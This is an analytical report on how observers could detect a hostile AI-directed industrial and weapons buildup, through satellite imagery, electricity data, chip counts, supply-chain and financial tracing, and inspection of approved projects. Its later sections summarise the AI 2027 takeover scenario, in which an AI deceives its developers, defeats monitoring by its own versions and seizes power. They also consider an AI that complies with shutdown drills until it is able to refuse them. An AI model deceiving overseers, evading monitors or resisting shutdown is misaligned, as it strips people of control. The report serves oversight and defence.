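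A search needs to find every large site without flagging too many other buildings. If a program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads, perhaps more than the number of real data centres above 10 MW, and somebody would have to check each one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore expects satellite and infrared images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

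Lowering the threshold makes checking harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Spotting a single growing site at 0.1 MW instead of 10 MW would add 6.6 doublings of warning, as much as the entire warning in the earlier worked example. But observers would have to examine tens of thousands of data centres, hidden among millions of shops, offices and clinics with similar equipment.

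A fixed 10 MW threshold also becomes less reassuring over time. In Epoch's projection for Omaha in 2028, each megawatt supports about 2,300 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000, more than twice as many as in Koopmanschap and Barten's calculation.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think observers could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They base a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster on a count of missing chips. The finding that sites above 10 MW are mostly detected therefore applies to ordinary data centres and is optimistic for hostile ones.

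### What electricity use adds

Utilities know how much electricity each customer draws and when. An office uses far more by day than at night, while a data centre draws nearly constant power around the clock. The load factor, average power divided by peak power, measures how steady demand is. A hypothetical office complex that draws 10 MW for ten hours and 3 MW for the other 14 has a load factor of 59%. A data centre that stays between 9 and 10 MW has one above 90%.

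A flat load rules out an office but fits many other kinds of customer. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories run continuously because stopping is costly or damages the product. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and bitcoin mines also run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts and up to 500 MW at a single site. A utility would notice a 10 MW load but could not tell from the load alone what kind of site was using it.

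Data centres do not use power at a perfectly constant rate. Epoch estimates that they use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so a strict test for constant power use could miss some of them.

Electricity data are much more useful alongside a satellite image. Ten megawatts in a 2,000-square-metre building is five kilowatts per square metre, dozens of times what an office would use. A paper mill drawing the same power would be much larger and would have stacks of timber or pulp outside. The two methods also fail for different reasons, so a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity.

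For factories, a change in the daily pattern of power use may be more informative than the pattern itself. A plant that works day shifts uses less power at night. If robots replaced the workers and ran continuously, as estimates of very fast industrial growth assume, night-time power use would rise towards the daytime level. Hiring a night shift could also cause this, but an inspector could check by visiting. This sign would become less useful as more ordinary factories automated.

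Utility records are rarely available to outsiders, so a government can use them much more easily at home than abroad. They also omit power that a site generates for itself. On-site generation is becoming normal; Stargate Abilene, for example, relied at first on its own gas turbines. Turbines of that size are visible from above, which is one more reason to use satellite images and electricity records together.

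### Arms factories

Factories would produce most of the force in a hostile buildup, but they have no single feature as recognisable as a data centre's cooling plant. A factory that assembles robots might look like any other light industrial building, with a large roof and trucks at the doors. Missile and explosives plants are easier to recognise because their buildings are spread out and surrounded by earth banks, so that an accident in one does not set off the next.

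In November 2025, CNN published an analysis of satellite images, maps and government documents covering 136 Chinese sites linked to missile production or to the branch of the army that operates the missiles. More than 60% showed signs of expansion, according to LaPresse (2025), and together they had added over 2 million square metres of built-up area since early 2020. The images showed new towers, bunkers and embankments, and sometimes parts of missiles. Of the 99 manufacturing sites, CNN found that 65 had grown, according to Asia Times. Construction doubled after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi.

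Analysts have followed Chinese warhead production in the same way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), in a story from *The Washington Post*, reported that images and expert analysis from two non-profit groups, Open Nuclear Network and VERTIC, showed construction speeding up from 2021 at several key sites. These included plants thought to make the plutonium cores of warheads and the explosives that set them off, though images of a building's roof cannot confirm what is made inside. The Federation of American Scientists had been similarly careful about China's suspected missile silos, describing them as "apparent" and "probable" after studying hundreds of images.

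This is strong evidence that outsiders can follow the growth of large, fixed arms plants in a secretive country. It is weaker evidence that they could discover such plants, because CNN's analysts had maps and documents showing where to look. China also may not have tried hard to hide the work, since visible missile factories may help to deter an enemy.

Floor space is also a loose measure of output. One Beijing factory that makes the DF-26, a ballistic missile that can reach the American base on Guam, expanded by almost 50%, according to the Ukrainian outlet Babel. If the expansion took from early 2020 to late 2025 and output grew with floor space, the plant's output was doubling about every ten years. But a manufacturer can also raise output by adding shifts, buying better machines or reorganising the work, without expanding the building. Davidson and Hadshar's guess that AI could raise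 output tenfold before anyone built new robots would mean more than three doublings with very little change visible in satellite images.

### Small and dispersed production

Ukraine's drone industry shows how much an armed force can produce without large factories. Since 2022, hundreds of Ukrainian firms have made small drones, many of them in modest workshops, and volunteers have assembled some at home. The government counted well over a million drones delivered in 2024. Assembling a small drone takes only benches and hand tools, and uses so little power and floor space that the methods used to find a 10 MW data centre would not detect the workshop.

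Russia has had strong reason to find Ukraine's workshops, and it has satellites, spies and missiles to use against them. It has hit some of them, yet production kept growing. An AI building weapons against people's will might not match Ukraine's performance, because it would lack the cooperative population, government protection and government money that Ukraine's workshops have.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is a starker case. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used drones to strike Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. President Zelensky said the operation had taken a year, six months and nine days to prepare. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Even by the American estimate, Russia lost bombers and other aircraft that it could not easily replace. It had no warning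 from satellite images of a growing industrial site.

Spreading production across many small sites makes each one hard to find but raises the chance that someone finds at least one. Suppose that a neighbour, supplier or inspector has a 1% chance of noticing something wrong at a given workshop in any month. With 100 workshops, the chance that somebody notices at least one is 63% a month. The discoverer would learn little about how many other workshops exist, and finding them would depend on records, deliveries and people, which satellites can't photograph.

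Some stages of production are also much harder to spread across small sites than assembly is. Battery cells, magnets and chips mostly come from large plants, and Ukraine's workshops have relied heavily on Chinese factories for their parts. Monitors who cannot find the workshops may therefore still be able to detect their purchases.

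## Tracing components, orders and money

Monitors can look for the purchases behind a hidden buildup by counting parts, studying orders or tracing payments. Counting works best for AI chips because few companies make them.

### Counting AI chips

A material balance compares what factories have produced with what monitors can locate, and any difference counts as missing until someone explains it. Nuclear inspectors keep such accounts for uranium and plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data on production and ownership to draw one up for AI chips.

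| Step | Millions | Share of production |
|---|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | 78% |
| Left over | 4.5 | 22% |
| Part of the leftover attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Part with other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 | 17% |
| Impossible to place after further tracing (rough guess) | About 1 | About 5% |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

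A hidden site cannot hold more chips than are missing, so the largest possible one would have about a million H100-equivalents. It would draw about a gigawatt, and satellites would easily find it. Counting chips and searching by satellite work best together, because they limit both the total number of hidden chips and the size of each site. If every hidden site had to stay below 10 megawatts, a million H100-equivalents would need at least 100 sites, and a neighbour or supplier might notice any of them.

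The bound is loose because it comes from subtracting traced ownership from production, and both numbers are large. If each were uncertain by 5%, and the errors were independent, the difference would be uncertain by about 1.3 million. That is more than the million the count is supposed to isolate, and that million is itself a judgement about how much further tracing would achieve.

Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch had identified facilities holding only 15% of the 20.2 million. Epoch's newer figure is 46%, which still leaves the location of more than half the stock unknown.

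Even this rough count is possible only because the supply chain passes through a handful of companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Auditors can also check these companies' records against each other. Suppose memory makers ship 80 million memory stacks in a year, enough for 10 million AI chips at eight stacks each. If chip companies report making only 9 million chips, auditors can ask where the other 8 million stacks went. An AI that falsified one company's sales records would create a mismatch with the other companies' records.

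A supplier can still be wrong about who its customers are. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, from TSMC in violation of US export controls. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made, but its records had the wrong buyer, and counting production more carefully would not have corrected that.

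### What smuggling reveals about the count

Chip smuggling to China roughly shows how many chips can leave a supply chain that governments are already watching. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations that covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for false allegations, it made a median guess that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

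Epoch made a separate estimate from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handled. The medians of the two estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement is encouraging, though both estimates use some of the same cases. The top of the interval is about 2.5 doublings above the bottom, which would be a difference of two and a half years of warning if a buildup doubled every year.

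The smuggled chips may make up much of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot place. Epoch's figures imply that China legally bought or domestically produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.12 million that the balance attributes to China. The smuggled chips would then be in the "other owners" row.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, is an example of this method applied to one company. According to reporting cited by Epoch, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. The comparison was possible because Nvidia could inspect its customer's data centres.

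An inspection by the seller does not rule out smuggling, however. One $120 million order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch lists the order's 2,400 chips among the smuggling cases.

### How much a state could divert

Governments would want to know how many chips a determined state could keep out of the count. *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI development, locate their chips and move them to data centres that both can audit. The plan depends on an estimate of how many chips a state could hide.

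Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. He says most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and that investigators would find the rest through customer records.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post about further research quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects as estimating, with 80% confidence, that a Chinese diversion effort could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. Alexander's leftover 1.5% is slightly above that range. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, roughly what the scenario assumes for the start of 2029, the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

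The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips starting one year before the agreement, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. It measures what China could hold when the agreement starts without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American officials might have a good deal of suggestive evidence and still count as having missed the diversion.

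The range is also more optimistic than today's public figures, which leave about 5% of chips unaccounted for and suggest that smugglers took about 3% to China. The comparison isn't exact, because smugglers had two years and governments know about some of what they took. Governments could also demand records that Epoch's researchers can't see. Still, the estimate depends on a much better count than anyone has published.

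The dispute has mostly been about what a hidden project could do with its chips. Alexander reports a calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, in which one of the scenario's authors replies to critics, says a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. It puts the chance that the project would match top human experts, undetected, before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly degrade at about 50%.

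The reader who quoted the range objected that a human brain may run at about one petaflop per second (a million billion operations each second), so 1.5 million H100-equivalents could simulate a great many brains. If someone built an AI as efficient as a brain, a small hidden stock of chips would be enough. The author replied that such leaps are rare and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is reasonable evidence about the past, but it is weaker if highly capable AIs are doing the research.

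The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more confident that people would discover a hidden network. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that governments would locate so many chips at the outset that little would be left to hide. It also argues that a network spread over tens of thousands of sites would need technicians to visit each one, and that some technicians would talk. The second argument would fail if robots did the maintenance. Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried, because they expect finding hidden capacity to become the hardest part of enforcement as the number of chips needed for dangerous AI falls.

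According to an article in War on the Rocks, each additional check in an AI agreement may expose strategically valuable information, and limiting that exposure leaves some uncertainty. States may therefore refuse the access that a 98.5% count would require.

The AI Futures Project says that its uncertainty is substantial and that many on its team had different intuitions. Its estimate is also for a government, which can order its own customs officers and companies to help. A misaligned AI without a state's help would probably divert less. An AI that already kept chip companies' accounts could divert more, but the estimate doesn't cover that case.

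The count excludes phones and home computers because billions of people own them. They are also a poor substitute for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the scenario's estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Running a finished model takes much less computing power, so the estimate is less reassuring for an AI that already exists.

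### Counting parts for robots and weapons

Chips are unusual because few companies make them and because a large share of them go into the machines that monitors care about. Other parts may have few makers but enormous civilian uses, which makes a count much less sensitive. The smallest hidden fleet that a count could reveal depends on three numbers:

smallest detectable fleet = yearly supply × error in the count ÷ amount each machine needs

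The table applies this to humanoid robots, with an error of 1%. The magnet and battery figures are rough and assume that each robot contains three kilograms of magnets and two kilowatt-hours of battery.

| Part | Who makes it | Yearly supply | Robots that a 1% error could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers | A few specialists, mainly in Japan and China | Enough for about 500,000 humanoids | 5,000 |
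| Rare-earth magnets | China makes about nine-tenths | About 250,000 tonnes | More than 800,000 |
| Lithium-ion battery cells | Large plants, mostly in China | More than 1,000 gigawatt-hours | More than 5 million |

Reducers, the gear units in robot joints, are therefore the best candidate. An error of 5,000 robots is small next to the fleet of 70,000 in the earlier example, but an error of 800,000 would be more than large enough to hide it. Production of magnets and batteries is nearly as concentrated as that of chips, but most of them go into cars and electronics. Their makers could still report large orders from unfamiliar customers.

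This ranking could change as robots change. Some designs may use fewer precision gears, and an AI with its own gear factory would not have to buy any. Monitors would then have to watch the machine tools that cut the gears. Some makers already fit their most precise machines with a sensor that locks the machine if anyone moves it, until the maker agrees to unlock it. But machine tools last for decades and change hands often, so counting only new ones would miss a large existing stock.

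Small electric motors are too widespread to count, because thousands of factories make them for fans, toys, power tools and cars. Explosives ingredients are also hard to count. Factories make tens of millions of tonnes of ammonium nitrate a year, mostly for fertiliser and mining, so a 1% counting error would be hundreds of thousands of tonnes. Governments rely on reports of unusual events instead. European Union rules require sellers to report suspicious purchases of explosives ingredients, and significant losses or thefts, within 24 hours. Counting works better for finished military explosives, because far fewer plants make them.

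### Orders and the A.Q. Khan network

An order can give warning before delivery, whereas a count shows that something is missing only after it has gone. If a robot maker delivers six months after a customer orders, it knows about the purchase six months before the buyer's fleet grows. This helps because a buyer's stock can jump on the day of a delivery.

Some buyers publish evidence of their purchases. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military released over three years, and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) uses contract records to follow purchases by Chinese universities with military or police connections. A hostile AI would be unlikely to advertise for suppliers, but a university or government agency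 it worked through might have to.

Orders are harder to interpret during a boom. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, chip orders to Southeast Asia surged over the past year while data centre construction was booming there. Many Chinese subsidiaries are based in the region, and it is unclear how many of the chips went to Chinese firms.

Abdul Qadeer Khan's network shows how long people can have good procurement evidence without acting on it. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers, and Pakistan bought many of the parts it needed from European firms. In 1978 a British MP asked in Parliament about an order for inverters, electrical devices that can control a centrifuge's speed. Britain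 tightened its export controls that year, but some of the inverters had already been shipped.

Khan and his partners later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In 1995, nuclear inspectors found a 1990 Iraqi memo recording an offer of help in Khan's name. Iraq had suspected a trap, and Pakistan denied the offer. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that by April 2000 analysts could see Khan supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By July 2002 they had concluded that his network was central to Libya's weapons programme.

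Britain and the United States then had to choose between stopping the sales and watching longer to find the rest of the network. They acted in October 2003, when they had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy and seized thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Libya later reported that another container from the same ship had arrived after the seizure.

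Forty-two months passed between the assessment of April 2000 and the seizure. Officials knew who was responsible for at least the last 15 months, so better evidence about the orders would have saved little of that time. Politics also delayed action. Pakistan was an important American ally against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and again after September 2001. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because it wanted to keep watching him.

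Watching did let governments dismantle more of the network at once. The same choice would be much riskier in an industrial buildup, because a stock that doubled every year would grow 11-fold in 42 months.

### Following the money

Financial records can connect orders that look harmless on their own. If 25 companies each buy 400 robots, the suppliers may not notice anything unusual. But a register of beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company, even through other companies) could show that one person controls all 25 buyers and therefore all 10,000 robots.

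Access to these registers has worsened. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that had opened them to the general public, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. If a company served an AI, a register would show only the company's human owner.

Banks must also report transactions they suspect are criminal. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year, so a report about a hostile buildup would be easy to overlook. Institutions normally have 30 days to file after noticing suspicious activity, and a buildup that doubled in size every two weeks would grow more than fourfold in that time.

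*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that auditors could find undisclosed purchases of computing equipment, much as anti-money-laundering investigators can detect people who split payments to stay below a reporting threshold. Epoch's figures are less encouraging. It based its guess for smuggling partly on evidence that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Catching one offender often reveals earlier deals, but that helps much less if the machines are already running.

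Spending that does not fit the buyer's business is a more specific sign. American prosecutors say one customer of the server maker Supermicro lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying, and most of the servers went to China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The table lists similar indicators for an industrial buildup.

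| Indicator | Who would see it first | Common harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders larger than the buyer can house, power or use | Suppliers, landlords, utilities | Resale, or a new site that is not finished |
| Many small buyers with one beneficial owner | Company registries, tax authorities | Developers using holding companies |
| Heavy capital spending by a firm with few human staff | Lenders, auditors, tax authorities | Data centres and power stations |
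| Large output but few sales | Auditors, tax authorities | Stockpiling, or machines for the firm's own use |
| Parts bought in the proportions that one weapon needs | Parts makers comparing records | A licensed arms company |

The ratio of spending to staff will become less useful as automation spreads. A factory with $500 million of machinery and 50 employees, or $10 million of equipment per person, would look odd in most industries today but may be normal in a robot economy. Whether a firm sells what it makes should stay informative for longer, because a firm without sales needs outside money to continue, and investigators can ask its investors what they expected in return.

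All of these records cover things that someone makes or buys. An AI that seized existing weapons, or took command of civilian robots already sold, might buy nothing. In that case, every component would still be with its registered owner and the accounts would balance.

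## Telling a hostile buildup from growth that people approved

The searches and counts described so far are meant to find things out of place, such as an undeclared site or missing chips. Authorised growth, meaning industrial expansion that people with legal authority have approved and paid for, would leave few such traces, because governments would have approved the sites and the accounts would balance. If a hostile AI were directing this growth, observers could watch every stage and still get no warning.

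### A buildup that everyone could see

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells this story in detail. In the one of its two endings that leads to a takeover, a fictional American company runs Agent-5, an AI with goals of its own. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building dangerous new weapons, and it promises to match them within months. Chinese AIs make the same case about the US in Beijing.

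Both governments respond by creating special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and let AI act as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

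In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace their AIs with a shared successor, which inherits the hidden goals of both. Early investors are now trillionaires, so other countries readily open zones too. By early 2030 robots have filled the zones and much of the ocean, and the AI easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it attacks with biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors.

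In this story, the buildup isn't hidden. Some people warn that the AI is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial, and the public has stopped listening because earlier predictions of disaster did not come true. Public trust in the AI grows each week without an attack.

The first factory would also come too late to give any warning time. The narrator judges that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the zones open after that. People could still have physically stopped the AI around then, because they had more machinery and controlled the nuclear weapons. But officials were unlikely to decide to stop it, because they almost always accepted its recommendations.

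In the other ending, the company discovers in late 2027 that its AI is deceiving it, shuts the AI down and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. The United States and China still open special economic zones. American plants build about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that buying and converting a tenth of those plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. The company is worth $10 trillion, so it can pay with a fraction of a percent of its shares, and the factories' owners are eager to join. Total robot production is on course to reach a million a month by the middle of 2028.

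That is about six months sooner than in the ending where the AI kills everyone. An observer who ranked the two booms by robot output would have worried more about the one that wasn't hostile. Both endings are fiction, so they aren't evidence of how often a real boom would be hostile. But the zones, the waivers and the robots are nearly the same in both, and the endings differ in the AI's goals and whether people can check them.

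### How much ordinary growth there already is

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. In the earlier example, observers notice the buildup when it reaches 70,000 humanoid robots. At $100,000 each, those robots would cost about $7 billion, or about 1% of what the four companies planned to spend.

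Data centres' electricity demand is rising too. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. Forecasts vary widely. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, projected in 2024 that American data centres would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028. The difference is equivalent to a constant load of 29 gigawatts, enough for 2,900 sites of 10 megawatts. A large hostile buildup could therefore be included in the national total without pushing it outside the forecast range.

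Applications for grid connections are even harder to interpret. Berkeley Lab counted about 2,300 gigawatts of American power plants and storage waiting for a connection at the end of 2024, well over the total capacity of all the plants then running. Most of these projects will never be built. By the end of 2023, developers had built only 14% of the capacity proposed in applications from 2000 to 2018. Data centre developers also apply to several utilities for the same project and build wherever they get power first. It is therefore normal for a project to change size and then disappear from the queue.

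Rapid growth in robot production would not stand out either. Epoch AI estimates that between 2022 and 2025 output doubled every six months for humanoid robots and every ten months for four-legged ones. Epoch calls the humanoid trend anomalous, partly because it started from a tiny base. Even so, people were already increasing production of these robots at a rate that would look alarming in almost any other industry, so a short doubling time is weak evidence of hostility.

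Growth also makes a fixed threshold less useful. The earlier argument that nobody could secretly gather enough phones and computers to train a leading AI depends on production staying near its present level. Astral Codex Ten notes that *AI 2040* treats a boom in consumer hardware as a risk for this reason. The plan suggests that if output were heading towards twice today's level, governments might cap it, have manufacturers redesign the chips so they cannot train AI, or both.

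### One hostile project in a thousand

Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial projects and a hostile AI controls one of them. Inspectors have an indicator that flags 95% of hostile projects (its sensitivity) and 5% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

It would flag about 50 of the 999 harmless projects, and it would very probably flag the hostile one. The chance that any particular flagged project is hostile is then:

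0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 999 × 0.05) = 1.9%

A second indicator of the same quality raises this to about 27% if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, because only two or three harmless projects would set off both.

| Indicators | Harmless projects flagged | Chance of flagging the hostile project | Chance that a flagged project is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 95% | 1.9% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 2.5 | 90% | 27% |
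| Two, where the second also flags half of the harmless projects that tripped the first | 25 | 90% | 3.5% |
| One, after its false alarm rate has risen to 40% | 400 | 95% | 0.2% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second for an industrial boom. A highly automated factory might have few staff, steady electricity use at night and heavy spending on machinery. An inspector who treated these as three separate warnings would be counting the automation three times. Records of who controls the factory's software would be more likely to provide new evidence.

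The last row shows how false alarms could increase as the economy changes. An indicator such as "few people work there" might flag 5% of harmless factories today and 40% once robots are common. Inspectors would have to recalculate the false alarm rate regularly, or they would keep trusting the indicator after it had become much weaker evidence of a hostile buildup.

An alarm with a 1.9% chance of being right can still be useful, because visiting 51 sites is much easier than visiting 1,000 and a visit does little harm to an honest owner. Bombing or seizing a factory on the same evidence would be indefensible. The false alarm rate that people can tolerate therefore depends on how they plan to respond.

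The calculation also assumes that each project is hostile or harmless independently of the others. This would be wrong in the *AI 2027* takeover, where one AI plans every American zone, so either all the zones are a threat or none is. Comparing the zones would not help inspectors spot a threat, and they would learn more by examining the AI that runs them than by visiting more factories.

### Civilian and military uses that look alike

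Governments have faced this problem in arms control. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that this alone does not prevent governments from limiting it. In their view, the prospects for limits depend on how easily outsiders can distinguish the two uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

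If a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish, monitors can stay at a distance. A missile silo has no everyday civilian purpose, so a satellite photograph may be enough. If the uses are hard to distinguish, monitors have to go inside and look closely. These inspections risk exposing more secrets when the technology is highly integrated into the military and the civilian economy. Inspectors who enter a plant that also supplies the air force or a leading exporter may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, so a government may refuse to let them in. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect agreements to be hardest to reach when a technology's uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is highly integrated.

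Factories that build general-purpose robots have both properties. A robot that loads lorries could carry ammunition after a software update, so an inspector would need to see the software as well as the machine. The same software might also run half the country's warehouses. That argument concerns rival states, though. A government can demand entry to factories on its own territory and punish owners who refuse, so inspection should be easier at home than abroad, as long as the government wants to know whether a buildup is hostile.

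Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), a study of how states have pursued nuclear weapons, describes how a threat can grow in the open. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) summarises three of the strategies Narang identifies. A state can sprint, racing openly for a bomb; hide, building one in secret; or hedge, developing the technology under the legal cover of a civilian programme while putting off the decision to make a weapon.

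Japan is the usual example of hedging. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which almost nine were in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. International inspectors assume about eight kilograms is enough for a bomb, so the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for more than a thousand. Japan publishes these figures, inspectors check the material, and there is no sign that Japan intends to build a weapon. Inspectors can estimate from the stock how many bombs Japan could make, but not whether it will decide to make any.

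Allison and Herzog point out that assembling a nuclear weapon is hard to observe because it can be done in a small laboratory. Monitors concentrate instead on the production of uranium and plutonium, which needs large plants. In an industrial buildup, turning civilian robots into a fighting force might be a similarly short and inconspicuous last step, so the period to watch is the years of factory building.

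States also hedge more when detection is good, according to Allison and Herzog, because secret work is then too risky. If an AI weighed its options like this, better satellites and chip counts would push it towards growth that people had approved. Inspecting approved sites would then become more important as the search for secret ones improved. This is an argument by analogy, and Allison and Herzog chose their model's starting values for illustration. Most states that hedged never built a bomb, and nobody knows whether an AI would show the same restraint.

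### Alabuga

Russia's Alabuga zone shows how an approved industrial site can become an arms plant. The Russian government created it in Tatarstan in 2005 to attract manufacturers with tax breaks and ready-made infrastructure. Ford's Russian joint venture and the American company 3M opened factories there. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western firms withdrew from Russia, and the zone began to build the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone, which Russia calls the Geran-2.

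Outsiders noticed quickly. In June 2023 the White House published a satellite image of the site and warned that a drone factory there could be fully operational early the next year. That August *The Washington Post* reported on leaked documents that set a target of 6,000 drones by the summer of 2025.

The factory beat the target. CNN reported Ukrainian intelligence estimates that it made 2,738 drones in 2023, 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, and more than 5,500 a month by the middle of 2025. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its estimates may be too high. If they are right, monthly output rose more than eightfold in a little over a year, doubling every four or five months. People did this without advanced AI or self-building factories.

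The satellite image alone could not have shown what the buildings were for. Outsiders learned that from documents and people. In 2024, the Associated Press interviewed African women who had answered advertisements for a work-study programme in fields such as catering and ended up assembling drones. If robots had done the assembly, there would have been no workers to interview.

Russia's government knew all this from the start because it had ordered the factory. It had authorised the growth that Ukraine saw as a hostile buildup. Legal approval only reassures people who trust whoever gave it. A neighbouring country might see the danger of an AI-run zone first, while the host government defended the project as its own.

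### Signs that separate the two

If a harmful project and a harmless one can have the same permits, buildings and growth rate, observers need to look at who controls each one. The most useful things to check seem to be who can halt the plant, who audits it, whether its output matches its declared purpose, and how much of it runs without people.

The ability to halt a plant is weak evidence of human control until somebody uses it. In *AI 2027*, people keep the legal right to refuse Agent-5's major plans, but nobody tests whether it would accept a refusal. Inspectors could ask when the last shutdown drill took place, who ordered it and how many minutes the machines took to stop. They could also count how often officials reject the AI's proposals. A 100% approval rate might mean that the proposals are excellent, but a captured committee would also approve everything.

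Some of the equipment for cutting a factory's power already exists for other purposes. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers with loads of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their demand when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. The law aims to prevent blackouts, but the same equipment would also help people stop a factory. It would be much less useful against a plant with its own generators. A patient AI could cooperate with every shutdown drill until it was strong enough to refuse, so the drills should test a switch that people operate by hand and that the AI cannot override.

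The value of an audit depends on who does the checking. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' takeover ending, earlier and current versions of the same AI monitor Agent-5, and the monitoring has failed completely. AIs also wrote the documents arguing that Agent-5 is safe. An auditor should therefore use different software from the plant, hold its own records and depend on someone outside the project for its job. If an auditor cannot explain a finding without asking the system under audit, that would be a sign of trouble.

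Comparing a plant's output with its declared purpose can reveal that it makes something it should not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a chemical counts as a weapon similarly depends on its purpose. For a robot factory, inspectors could compare deliveries with customers' own records and check whether the customers have work for the machines. This would not have caught Agent-5, because its zones were supposed to produce weapons and more factories, and they did. The comparison can only reveal departures from what was declared, so approvals should state limits, such as how much of the output may go into expansion and how many armed machines the site may hold.

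Staffing is easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that making ten million humanoids a year would take between 40,000 and 120,000 factory workers, or one worker for every 83 to 250 robots. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at a factory meant to make 10,000 robots a year, or one for every 20 robots. A plant that shipped several thousand robots a year per worker would be operating almost without people.

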